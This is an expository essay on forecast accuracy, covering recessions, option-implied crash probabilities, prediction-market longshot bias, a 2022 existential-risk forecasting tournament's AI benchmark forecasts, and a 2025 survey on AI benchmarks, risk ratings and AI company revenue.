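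Economists may also hold back warnings to protect their reputations, since being alone in predicting a recession that never comes looks worse than missing one that most others missed too. If a false alarm hurts a forecaster's reputation twice as much as a correct warning helps it, giving a warning helps their reputation on average only when the chance of recession exceeds two-thirds.

An and colleagues looked at economic booms for evidence on why forecasters miss recessions. If forecasters missed recessions only because they were afraid of predicting bad news, they should have predicted booms well. But even in December of a boom year, their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. The researchers take this as some evidence that forecasters lacked information rather than incentives. The result can't rule out a fear of standing apart from colleagues, though, because that fear would discourage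 bold forecasts in either direction.

### How option prices imply a probability

A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, called the strike price, by a certain date. Investors buy puts on a share index as insurance against a crash.

Suppose an index stands at 100. A trader buys a put with a strike price of 80 and sells one with a strike price of 79. If the index ends at 79 or lower, the first put pays one dollar more than the trader owes on the second. If it ends at 80 or higher, neither pays anything. The pair is therefore nearly a bet that pays one dollar if the index falls by a fifth or more. If the pair costs 5.8 cents, the implied probability of that fall is about 5.8%.

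The true probability is probably lower, because a dollar is worth more in a crash, when people have lost money and perhaps their jobs. They will pay extra for a bet that pays out at such a time, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back. If the true chance of a crash is *p* and a dollar is worth *k* times as much in a crash as otherwise, the implied probability (ignoring interest) is

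*q* = *pk*/(*pk* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* = 2% and *k* = 3, this gives 0.06/1.04, or 5.8%. The same formula gave the dishonest report that scores best when organisers multiply a forecaster's penalty if disaster strikes. In both cases, weighting an outcome more heavily inflates the probability assigned to it.

Nobody can observe *k* directly. In a standard model, an investor who loses a fifth of their wealth values an extra dollar (1/0.8)^γ times as much as before, where γ measures how much they dislike risk. A γ of 5 gives a *k* of about 3. But a price of 5.8 cents is also consistent with a true chance of 3% and a *k* of 2, or 1.2% and a *k* of 5.

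The value investors place on a dollar in a crash also changes over time. If fear leads them to value it six times as much instead of three, option prices imply a 10.9% risk of a crash when the true risk is still 2%. Martin and Shi (2025), in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile*, call this the "crying wolf" problem. They found that unadjusted option prices severely overstate the risk of a crash during crises. For individual companies, they derived a lower limit on the probability of a crash that proved a good forecast, even on data they had not used to develop it. Whole markets crash too rarely for such a test.

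### Options before three crashes

The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by about 20% on 19 October 1987 (Carlson, 2006). In *The Crash of '87*, Bates examined S&P 500 futures option prices from 1985 to 1987 for signs that investors had expected the crash. He fitted a model in which the market mostly moves smoothly but occasionally jumps, to find what jumps would explain the prices.

Investors seemed to fear a large fall in the market from October 1986 to August 1987, when puts that would pay out only after a steep decline became unusually expensive. But in the two months before the crash, neither the prices nor the model indicated strong fear of one. An observer who relied on these signals to time the crash would have become less worried just before it happened.

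After the 1987 crash, investors kept paying for protection against another one. Bates studied option prices from 1988 to 1993 in *Post-'87 crash fears in the S&P 500 futures option market* and found that they implied more large moves than the market produced. But six years is a short period for judging rare events. If the true chance of a crash were 5% a year, there would be a 74% chance of seeing none in six years, so the options may have been less overpriced than they look.

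Gormsen and Jensen (2018), in *Higher-Moment Risk*, estimated the chance of a "two-sigma" loss on the stock market, meaning a loss twice as large as the market's typical movement at the time. Their estimates ranged from 3.3% to 11%, compared with 2.3% for a normal distribution, and were high just before the 2008 crisis began. These estimates are easy to misread because the size of a two-sigma loss changes with the market's typical movement.

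This was a weaker warning than it sounds, because two-sigma losses are smaller when markets are calm. If shares typically move by 3% in a month, a two-sigma loss is 6%, but in a panic, when they might typically move by 15%, it is 30%. The estimate therefore suggests that the calm was more fragile than it looked, not that investors expected anything like the collapse of late 2008. Gormsen and Jensen also found that this risk tends to peak in calm periods, so investors could not have used a high reading to predict when the crisis would come.

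Options gave little warning of the market crash at the start of the pandemic either. On 20 February 2020, the S&P 500 did not yet reflect the crisis. *What do Index Options Teach us About Covid-19?* (Jackwerth, 2020) found that option prices showed the full impact only on 16 March. Firms had bought protection before the index crashed, while ordinary customers bought it when shares were already recovering.

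### What investors believe about crashes

Investors' stated beliefs are much further from the historical record than option prices are. The economist Robert Shiller has surveyed American investors since 1989, and his team now mails about 300 questionnaires a month to wealthy individuals and institutional investors. Among other things, respondents estimate the probability of a "catastrophic stock market crash" in the United States within six months, like those of 28 October 1929 or 19 October 1987, including one that spreads from abroad.

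In *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2024) analysed 16,214 survey responses about the probability of a stock market crash like those of October 1929 and October 1987 in the next six months. The average answer was 19.3%. Between October 1929 and the end of 1988, such crashes happened at a rate of about 1.7% per six months, and that rate is inflated because the period starts with one crash and ends soon after the other. Over the whole history of the Dow Jones index, the rate is about 1%.

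If the 19.3% estimate were right, the United States should have had about ten such crashes between 1996 and 2020. The only day that came close was 16 March 2020, when the Dow fell by nearly 13%, about as much as on 28 October 1929.

For comparison, the researchers used option prices to estimate the chance that the S&P 500 would fall by at least 15% over six months. Such a fall is much more likely than a one-day crash, yet the estimate averaged only 6.2%, close to how often these falls occurred between 1996 and 2020. The method includes a modest correction for investors' dislike of risk. Estimates from option prices therefore aren't always much too high, at least on average and for moderately large falls.

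The question's alarming wording does not appear to explain the high answers. The researchers gave each of 500 people online one of four versions of the question. One removed "catastrophic" and replaced "crash" with "decline", another replaced the two famous dates with a 20% fall, and another left out the part about other countries. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. In the main survey, investors who gave high probabilities were also more inclined to sell shares, which suggests that they meant at least part of what they wrote.

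Emotion seems to be involved. People who had recently had an earthquake nearby gave higher chances of a stock market crash, although a small earthquake has no bearing on share prices. Big lottery wins nearby lowered the estimates, and COVID-19 deaths nearby raised them. These effects help explain why answers vary, but they don't show how much of the gap between 19% and 1.7% comes from fear and how much from people's difficulty with small probabilities. Some respondents may write 20% to mean "unlikely but possible".

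### Long shots in prediction markets

Gamblers at the racetrack have long overpaid for bets on longshots. Economists call this the favorite–longshot bias, and it also appears on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts, from the market's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They recorded prices on the closing day and up to ten days earlier. Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as the closing date approached. But on average, buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

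Small errors in probability cause these large losses. A contract that costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time loses 40% of the buyer's money on average, while one that costs 95 cents and wins 98% of the time earns about 3%. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to their data implies that events priced at 10 cents happen about 8.6% of the time, those at 5 cents about 3.4%, and those at 2 cents only 0.3%, although a straight line is a rough approximation that close to zero.

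Traders on Kalshi either post an offer or accept someone else's. Those who accepted offers lost 31% on the average contract, compared with 10% for those who posted them, and they bought more of the cheap contracts. Only traders who accepted offers paid fees during the period studied, but the fee on a 5-cent contract was about a third of a cent, too little to explain most of the losses. In the researchers' model, modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to exaggerate small probabilities can produce this pattern.

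Kalshi's rules probably contribute too. Contracts are priced in whole cents, with a minimum of one cent, so a trader who buys "yes" on a one-in-a-thousand event pays at least ten times what the contract is worth.

A distant deadline also distorts prices. Suppose savings accounts pay 4% a year and the exchange pays no interest on deposits. A trader who buys "no" at 97 cents on a contract that closes in a year can earn at most 3.1%, so it isn't worth pushing the price of "yes" below about 4 cents, however unlikely the event. Earlier research on InTrade, a market that has since closed, fits this explanation: long shots were overpriced well before the deadline but not close to it. Kalshi's bias must have other causes, since it persists into the last day. Both effects could distort prices for contracts on distant events, such as a solution to the P versus NP problem in computer science.

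The bias on Kalshi may be shrinking. It was less than half as strong in early 2025 as in 2024, though the 2025 estimate is imprecise. Whelan, in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, predicts that it will continue to decline. More trading won't necessarily reduce it, because contracts with the most money staked on them showed nearly as much bias as most others. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a much older exchange for betting on elections, showed no such bias.

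Even in an unbiased market, the price can differ from the traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed that if traders stake everything on whichever side they prefer, a price *p* is consistent with an average belief anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At a price of 2 cents, the average belief could be anywhere from 0.04% to almost 4%.

### The same risk in different forms

The same risk can look negligible or alarming depending on how people express it. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a crash that would shrink the economy by 5% next year, and otherwise the economy will grow by 3%. An economist who publishes the average will forecast growth of 2.84%, and few readers will notice that the crash risk lowered the forecast by 0.16 points. A trader who values a dollar three times as much in a crash will price the risk at 5.8%. An investor who answers a survey may well put it at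 19%.

Only the investor has misjudged the probability. The economist's number is not wrong, but it was never designed to show a small chance of disaster, especially when the damage has a fat tail. The trader's price correctly reflects what insurance is worth to the buyer.

The Brier score penalizes that overestimate more heavily than a forecast that crashes are impossible. If crashes happen in 1.7% of six-month periods, someone who always forecasts 19.3% will have an average score of 0.048, nearly three times as bad as the 0.017 for someone who always forecasts zero. The log score reverses that ranking once a crash occurs.

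Users of forecasts can correct for some of these distortions. They can ask economists for the probability of a recession as well as a growth forecast, and adjust the probabilities of crashes and long shots implied by market prices towards historical rates. The second correction is least reliable in a crisis, because the price of insurance against a crash rises with both the likelihood of a crash and investors' fear of one.

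## The 2022 tournament and AI's Mathematical Olympiad gold in 2025

Adjusting a forecast towards the historical rate works only for events that have a history. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which focused on unprecedented disasters, such as human extinction from AI or an engineered virus. Its 172 questions also covered nearer-term developments, including the price of hydrogen and the scores of AI models on standard tests. By mid-2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of them.

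The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks or threats to humanity in general. Everyone began by forecasting alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants then debated in separate superforecaster and expert teams, which the organisers later merged. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For more distant questions, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers.

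The organisers wanted to see whether experts and superforecasters could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. The format may partly explain why views changed so little. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten their own reasoning. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

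### Four results in AI

In three of the AI questions, forecasters predicted the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. MATH has problems from high-school mathematics contests, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. In the fourth, they predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high-school students.

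The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* *forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

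A benchmark score can take almost any value, so the first three rows must refer to a range of scores, presumably scores at least as high as those the models reached.

The Olympiad gold came in July 2025, when OpenAI and then Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports. OpenAI's model earned 35 points out of 42, according to the announcement quoted on Simon Willison's blog. The medals were unofficial, and OpenAI's model was experimental, with no release planned for months. A strict reading of "win a gold medal" might have excluded both, but the institute counted the result.

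By then, people who followed the field thought AI had a much better than 2% chance of winning gold. Just before the contest, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, asked in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* whether this could be the year, and noted that Google's AlphaProof system had already set a high baseline. The tournament's participants could not take AlphaProof into account, because their forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Their 2.3% forecast was made nearly three years ahead and not updated, unlike the Ukraine forecasts, which people revised for months as evidence came in.

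Some people in 2022 gave AI a much better chance of winning Olympiad gold than the superforecasters did. Earlier that year, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet on whether an AI would do so by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives Yudkowsky's probability as 16%, seven times the superforecasters' estimate.

### Why participants expected slower progress

Some of the superforecasters' first answers were out of date when they gave them. On 29 June 2022 Google published Minerva, a language model that raised the best score on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50%. The median date of the tournament's first-round forecasts was in July. Steinhardt (2023) points out in *AI forecasting two years in* that the superforecasters still gave only a 5% chance in that round that the best score in 2024 would exceed 55%, five points above Minerva's score. The AI experts gave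 much higher forecasts, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva.

The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later rounds, but evidently not by enough. One participant had by then found Steinhardt's earlier forecasting contest, in which forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark and the actual score was 50.3%. The participant took this as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

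At least one participant in the tournament, a commenter on Steinhardt's post, skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. GPT-4 scored 86.4% when OpenAI announced it in March 2023. Most participants were uncertain about future MMLU scores partly because the companies building the models kept their results private, and general forecasting skill can't make up for missing information.

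Hadshar's post also quotes the teams' written reasoning on broader questions, such as when advanced AI would arrive. The same assumptions would have lowered their benchmark forecasts. Several teams argued that people had been predicting human-level AI for decades and had usually been too optimistic. Others expected current methods to stall without a fundamental breakthrough. One team compared AI progress to an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until it bends, and noted that nobody can tell in advance where the bend will be, which is true but gives no reason to expect it soon.

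The disagreement was largely over whether the reference class should be seventy-five years of predictions about AI, which give reason to discount the enthusiasts, or the previous two years of language models, which gave reason to discount the doubters. Teams mentioned both records. The recent one was the better guide to a test score in 2024 because it concerned the same kind of system and the same kind of test.

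Participants also expected companies to invest slowly. *Language models surprised us* (Cotra and Piper, 2023) reports that both groups thought the most expensive AI training run in 2030 would cost about $100 million to $180 million. According to a comment on the post by Lukas Finnveden, the teams argued that costs had been steady at around $10 million for a few years, that big companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of training text would favour smaller models. The experts had started with far higher estimates and lowered them after the discussions. Cotra and Piper expected a billion-dollar run by 2025.

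The table below comes from Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Algorithmic progress is the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. The figures here are yearly multiples, converted from the original logarithmic units.

| Yearly change | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | +34% to +91% | +6% to +11% | +6% to +20% |
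| Algorithmic progress | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |

Spending doubles in under two and a half years at Epoch AI's lowest growth rate and in more than six and a half years at the superforecasters' highest. Epoch AI's ranges are also estimates, but a forecaster who starts from the superforecasters' slower rates will probably underestimate language models' scores on every test.

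### One surprise or four

If the four AI results were independent, the superforecasters' chance of seeing all of them would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.000031,

or about 1 in 32,000. The same calculation for the experts gives about 1 in 500. Taken at face value, the first figure would show that the superforecasters' view of AI was hopeless.

It overstates the case, partly because multiplying four probabilities gives a small number almost whatever happens. A forecaster whose four results all landed exactly on the median would get ½⁴, or 1 in 16, with nothing to apologise for. A fairer test is to ask how often a well-calibrated forecaster would get a product as low as *c*. For four independent quantities, where each probability is the chance of a result at least that high, the answer is

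*c*(1 + *L* + *L*²/2 + *L*³/6), with *L* = −ln *c*.

This gives 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts. So if both groups' forecasts were sound, the superforecasters' results would still be surprising, while the experts' would be ordinary bad luck.

Assuming that the four outcomes are independent is the more serious problem. General progress in language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks, and the Olympiad models built on the same progress. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 saw a 5% chance of very fast progress. The four outcomes would then have chances of 90%, 80%, 95% and 40% if progress was very fast, and about 5%, 3%, 16% and 0.3% if it was slower. Averaged over the two cases, these match the superforecasters' published figures. But the chance of all four happening together rises to 1.4%, or about 1 in 73, because very fast progress makes each of them more likely.

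If the four outcomes were as closely linked as possible, the three likelier ones would happen whenever the least likely one did. The chance of all four would then be 2.3%, the figure for the Olympiad alone. The actual dependence lies between independence and this extreme, probably much closer to the extreme. The Olympiad is the least closely linked to the others, since it came later and required complete proofs instead of short answers.

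The same reasoning weakens the case for the experts. If the results were independent, the outcomes were about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the results were fully linked, they were only 3.7 times as probable (8.6% against 2.3%). Someone who started with odds of ten to one in favour of the superforecasters on AI would now favour the experts in the first case, but would still favour the superforecasters by nearly three to one in the second.

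### Simple rules and the crowd

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The simple rules do well on both, just as always predicting "no tornado" did in 1884.

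The rules are weakest where a good forecast would be most useful. By June 2023 the best MATH score had risen from 50% to 69.6% and the best MMLU score from about 68% to 86.4%, so a forecast of "no change" was badly wrong within a year. Extending the MATH trend in May 2022 would have predicted almost no progress, because the best published score had stood at around 7% since January 2021. Minerva then added more than 40 points in one step, and by July a forecaster could have justified nearly any slope. The Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of about 20%, so people with the right contacts could have known about part of the jump beforehand.

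The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that it beat a forecast of "no change", but no evidence that it beat a forecast that the trend would continue. Taking the median cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, but not those that most participants share, such as expecting investment in AI to level off.

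Progress in green technology, by contrast, was slower than participants expected:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts were further off on both. Their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters.

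### Whether the AI experts were lucky

A sceptic could explain both sets of results by saying that specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and that those in AI were lucky this time. Over the next three years, AI made extraordinary progress while hydrogen and carbon capture advanced disappointingly slowly, so the same optimism made only the AI specialists look insightful.

Very few AI specialists took part in the 2022 tournament, and only five to nine of them answered some of the questions about advanced AI. The organisers also recruited heavily from the effective altruism movement, where worry about powerful AI is common. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Forecasters also don't always underestimate AI. In a separate tournament with cash prizes, they underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated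 growth in computing power and research publications, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

But the earlier contest makes the luck explanation less plausible. In 2021, Steinhardt paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict scores on the same two benchmarks for June 2022. They expected 13% on MATH and 57% on MMLU, and the results were 50% and 68%. A forecaster who learned of those misses in the summer of 2022 had good reason to raise their next forecasts, whatever they believed about AI in the long run.

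Some forecasters predicted AI benchmark results accurately. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both near the middle, and the Metaculus crowd did slightly better. He ranks Metaculus and himself first, then the tournament's AI experts, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. He was grading his own forecasts on only two results, and the tournament's questions hadn't resolved when he wrote, so he judged its forecasts by comparing them with newer ones. But the institute's later scoring also ranked the experts above the superforecasters.

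So the superforecasters' forecasts in 2022 were too low for reasons they could have found at the time. It is much less clear whether AI experts have a lasting advantage. By 2025, the median forecaster in another survey came close on most benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. An April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still relies on Steinhardt's experiment for its evidence that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores. It recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away.

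### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views about human extinction deserve more trust, but so far it hasn't. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is less surprising given that, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants agreed much more about what AI would do in the next few years than about its dangers. If two groups give nearly the same forecast for 2024, the outcome can't show which of them is right about 2100.

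Karger and colleagues found that the people who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. That may explain the pattern, but people who expect AI to become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also make such forecasts, without any bias.

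The organisers are also testing whether people who are good at predicting other participants' answers make better long-range forecasts. Those people gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. The AI benchmarks are a reason for caution about this method, because even a perfect prediction of the crowd's answers in 2022 would have been wrong about the scores.

Other results also suggest that the long-range numbers are unreliable. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Wording also affected answers from members of the public, whose estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for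 odds, such as 1 in a million, instead of a percentage. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested them.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. If he has, the odds between the two forecasts will shift towards the experts by a factor of nine, but if he hasn't, they will shift towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09.

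## The 2025 AI survey: close on benchmarks, far off on revenue

The 2022 tournament's forecasts were nearly three years old when AI won Olympiad gold. Forecasts for a single year test more directly whether people understand how fast AI is moving. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to the public, asked people what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that 421 people responded, and that they could skip any question.

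AI Digest recruited the survey's respondents mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, although most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. This group was probably more prone than others to overestimate AI in 2025.

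### Benchmark scores

In five questions, respondents predicted the best score on a benchmark by the end of the year. They could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a reference solution by human experts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
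| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |

About 81% of all the ranges contained the result, almost exactly what good calibration requires. Five related results in one year are a small sample, but the superforecasters of 2022 had put the chance of outcomes like these at 7% to 20%. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3%, so the share in its row may refer to that lower figure.

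The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is partly a coincidence. In December, midway through the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had scored 24%. People who had already answered had a median forecast of about 10%, which o3 passed before 2025 began. People who answered later had a median of about 50%. The actual result and the overall median both fell between those two figures. On the survey's leaderboard, 138 people had answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. A different mix of early and late respondents would have produced a noticeably different median.

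The later group was also working from OpenAI's own test result of 24%, but when Epoch AI ran o3 itself, the score was closer to 19%. On SWE-Bench Verified, OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but the model had five attempts at each problem, and the survey's question allowed only one. Any forecaster who started from that score started too high, which may explain some of the overshoot.

The survey materials gave too low a starting score for Cybench. They listed the record as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given 72% from the correct starting score and halved the error. Some respondents also thought that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, but Anthropic published a score of 82% (32 correct out of 39).

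These forecasters were following AI closely, and other panels did worse. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score only 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026. The institute soon judged this forecast substantially too low.

### Risk ratings and biology

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The company rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical.

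| Risk | Change in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |

The average Brier score on the three questions with a known answer is 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone on, and it is not very surprising when an event given a 30% chance happens.

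OpenAI would give a "high" rating if a model could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give people with basic training in a field meaningful help in creating a threat. In explaining the 30%, many respondents argued that truly new threats were beyond the models, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But respondents underestimated how soon models could meaningfully help people with basic training, which was enough for a "high" rating.

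These questions also depended on how OpenAI organised its ratings. In April 2025 the company replaced its rating system and dropped persuasion from it. AI Digest then expected to void the biological and chemical question too, because the new system tracked those risks differently, but eventually resolved it as "yes". A forecaster who said 30% therefore had to predict a model's abilities, how OpenAI would rate them, and how AI Digest would resolve the question after the rating system it relied on had been replaced.

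Biosecurity experts made a more serious mistake in a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until about 2030, but a model had already done so. According to Epoch AI, both the experts and the superforecasters in the study drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biology.

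This was an error about the present, like the 2022 forecasts that people made without knowing about Minerva. Organisers can prevent some of these errors by testing the latest models before they ask the question, and by telling forecasters the scores.

### Revenue in 2025

Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test, not how much people use AI. Revenue is one of the few measures of use that anyone had forecast in advance. The survey asked what the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is roughly one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

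The median forecast for the companies' revenue was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, even though the respondents were more excited about AI than almost anyone else. Only 58% of their 80% ranges contained the actual figure, the lowest share for any question in the survey.

Epoch AI considers several explanations. One is that respondents may have misread the question and forecast total revenue for 2025, which is lower than the annualised figure for December when a company is growing. Of the 33 people who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant total revenue for the year, and the other 22 were too vague to classify.

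Even careful forecasters can't always tell whether they predicted annualised revenue or the year's total. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, forecast about $17 billion. In a review of her predictions for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she recalls misreading the question as asking for the year's total, which did turn out to be close to $17 billion. But she probably got her number by multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, which would give an annualised forecast whatever she thought she was predicting.

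That starting figure, $4.7 billion, was itself out of date. It included $3.6 billion for OpenAI from August 2024, and by December the combined total was about $6.4 billion. Whether this mattered depends on what respondents did with it:

| Starting figure | Growth | Forecast for December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion, treated as current | 3.4 times in a year | $16 billion |
| $4.7 billion, treated as 16 months old | 2.5 times a year | $16 billion |
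| $6.4 billion | 3.4 times | $22 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 2.5 times | $16 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 4.8 times (actual) | $30.4 billion |

If respondents overlooked the date of the starting figure, a correct one would have removed about two-fifths of the error. If they allowed for the date, the old figure didn't add to the error. Their written explanations often mention growth of two to three times a year, which better fits the view that they allowed for it. So their main mistake was probably the growth rate they expected.

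It was a reasonable mistake. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024. Companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, but even someone who expected no slowdown would have forecast about $20 billion. Growth had to speed up for the total to reach $30 billion, and almost nothing in the history of large technology companies suggested that it would.

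Forecasts made a little later weren't much better. In February 2025, nine people answered Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2025). Their median forecast was $18.2 billion, and they put a 75% chance on a total below $26.2 billion.

Forecasters underestimated revenue even while overestimating progress on benchmarks, so they were not simply too cautious about AI in general. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which used the same questions, at one point had medians of 59.8% for FrontierMath and 90.2% for SWE-Bench Verified, both well above the results, but its median for revenue was too low, at $20.6 billion. Cotra's forecasts were also too high on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue. She points out that this is the reverse of the conventional wisdom, which is that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful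 AI is in the real world.

The median respondent overestimated public concern, expecting the share of Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%. It rose to only about 0.6%. Raising every forecast of AI's effects on the world would have made the revenue forecast more accurate but this one less accurate.

### Revenue in 2026

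After the surprise of 2025, forecasters could assume that revenue growth in 2026 would continue at its recent pace or slow. Epoch AI fitted curves to OpenAI's and Anthropic's past revenue and found growth of 3.4 times a year for OpenAI and 10 times for Anthropic. The companies were reportedly planning for much slower growth, about 2.2 times for OpenAI and at most 4 times for Anthropic.

The table applies those rates to revenue at the end of 2025, assuming the companies' plans also refer to annualised revenue. The latest OpenAI figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report cited in Landymore (2026), *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The latest Anthropic figure comes from Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*.

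| | End of 2025 | End of 2026, company's plan | End of 2026, past trend | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $21 billion | $46 billion | $71 billion | $50 billion (end of November) |
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $36 billion at most | $90 billion | $81 billion (end of October) |

OpenAI has stayed close to its plan, while Anthropic has grown faster than the trend. Growth of ten times a year would have taken Anthropic to about $61 billion by October. Using company plans to forecast both companies, or the trend to forecast both, would have produced a large error for one of them. The trend still gave a good forecast of the total because its two errors partly cancelled.

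Other forecasts for Anthropic were also too low. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) projected revenue of $15 billion to $20 billion for the year. Anthropic took in $28.5 billion from April to September alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* (2026) reports that the company told investors its run rate would pass $50 billion by the end of July. The run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by then.

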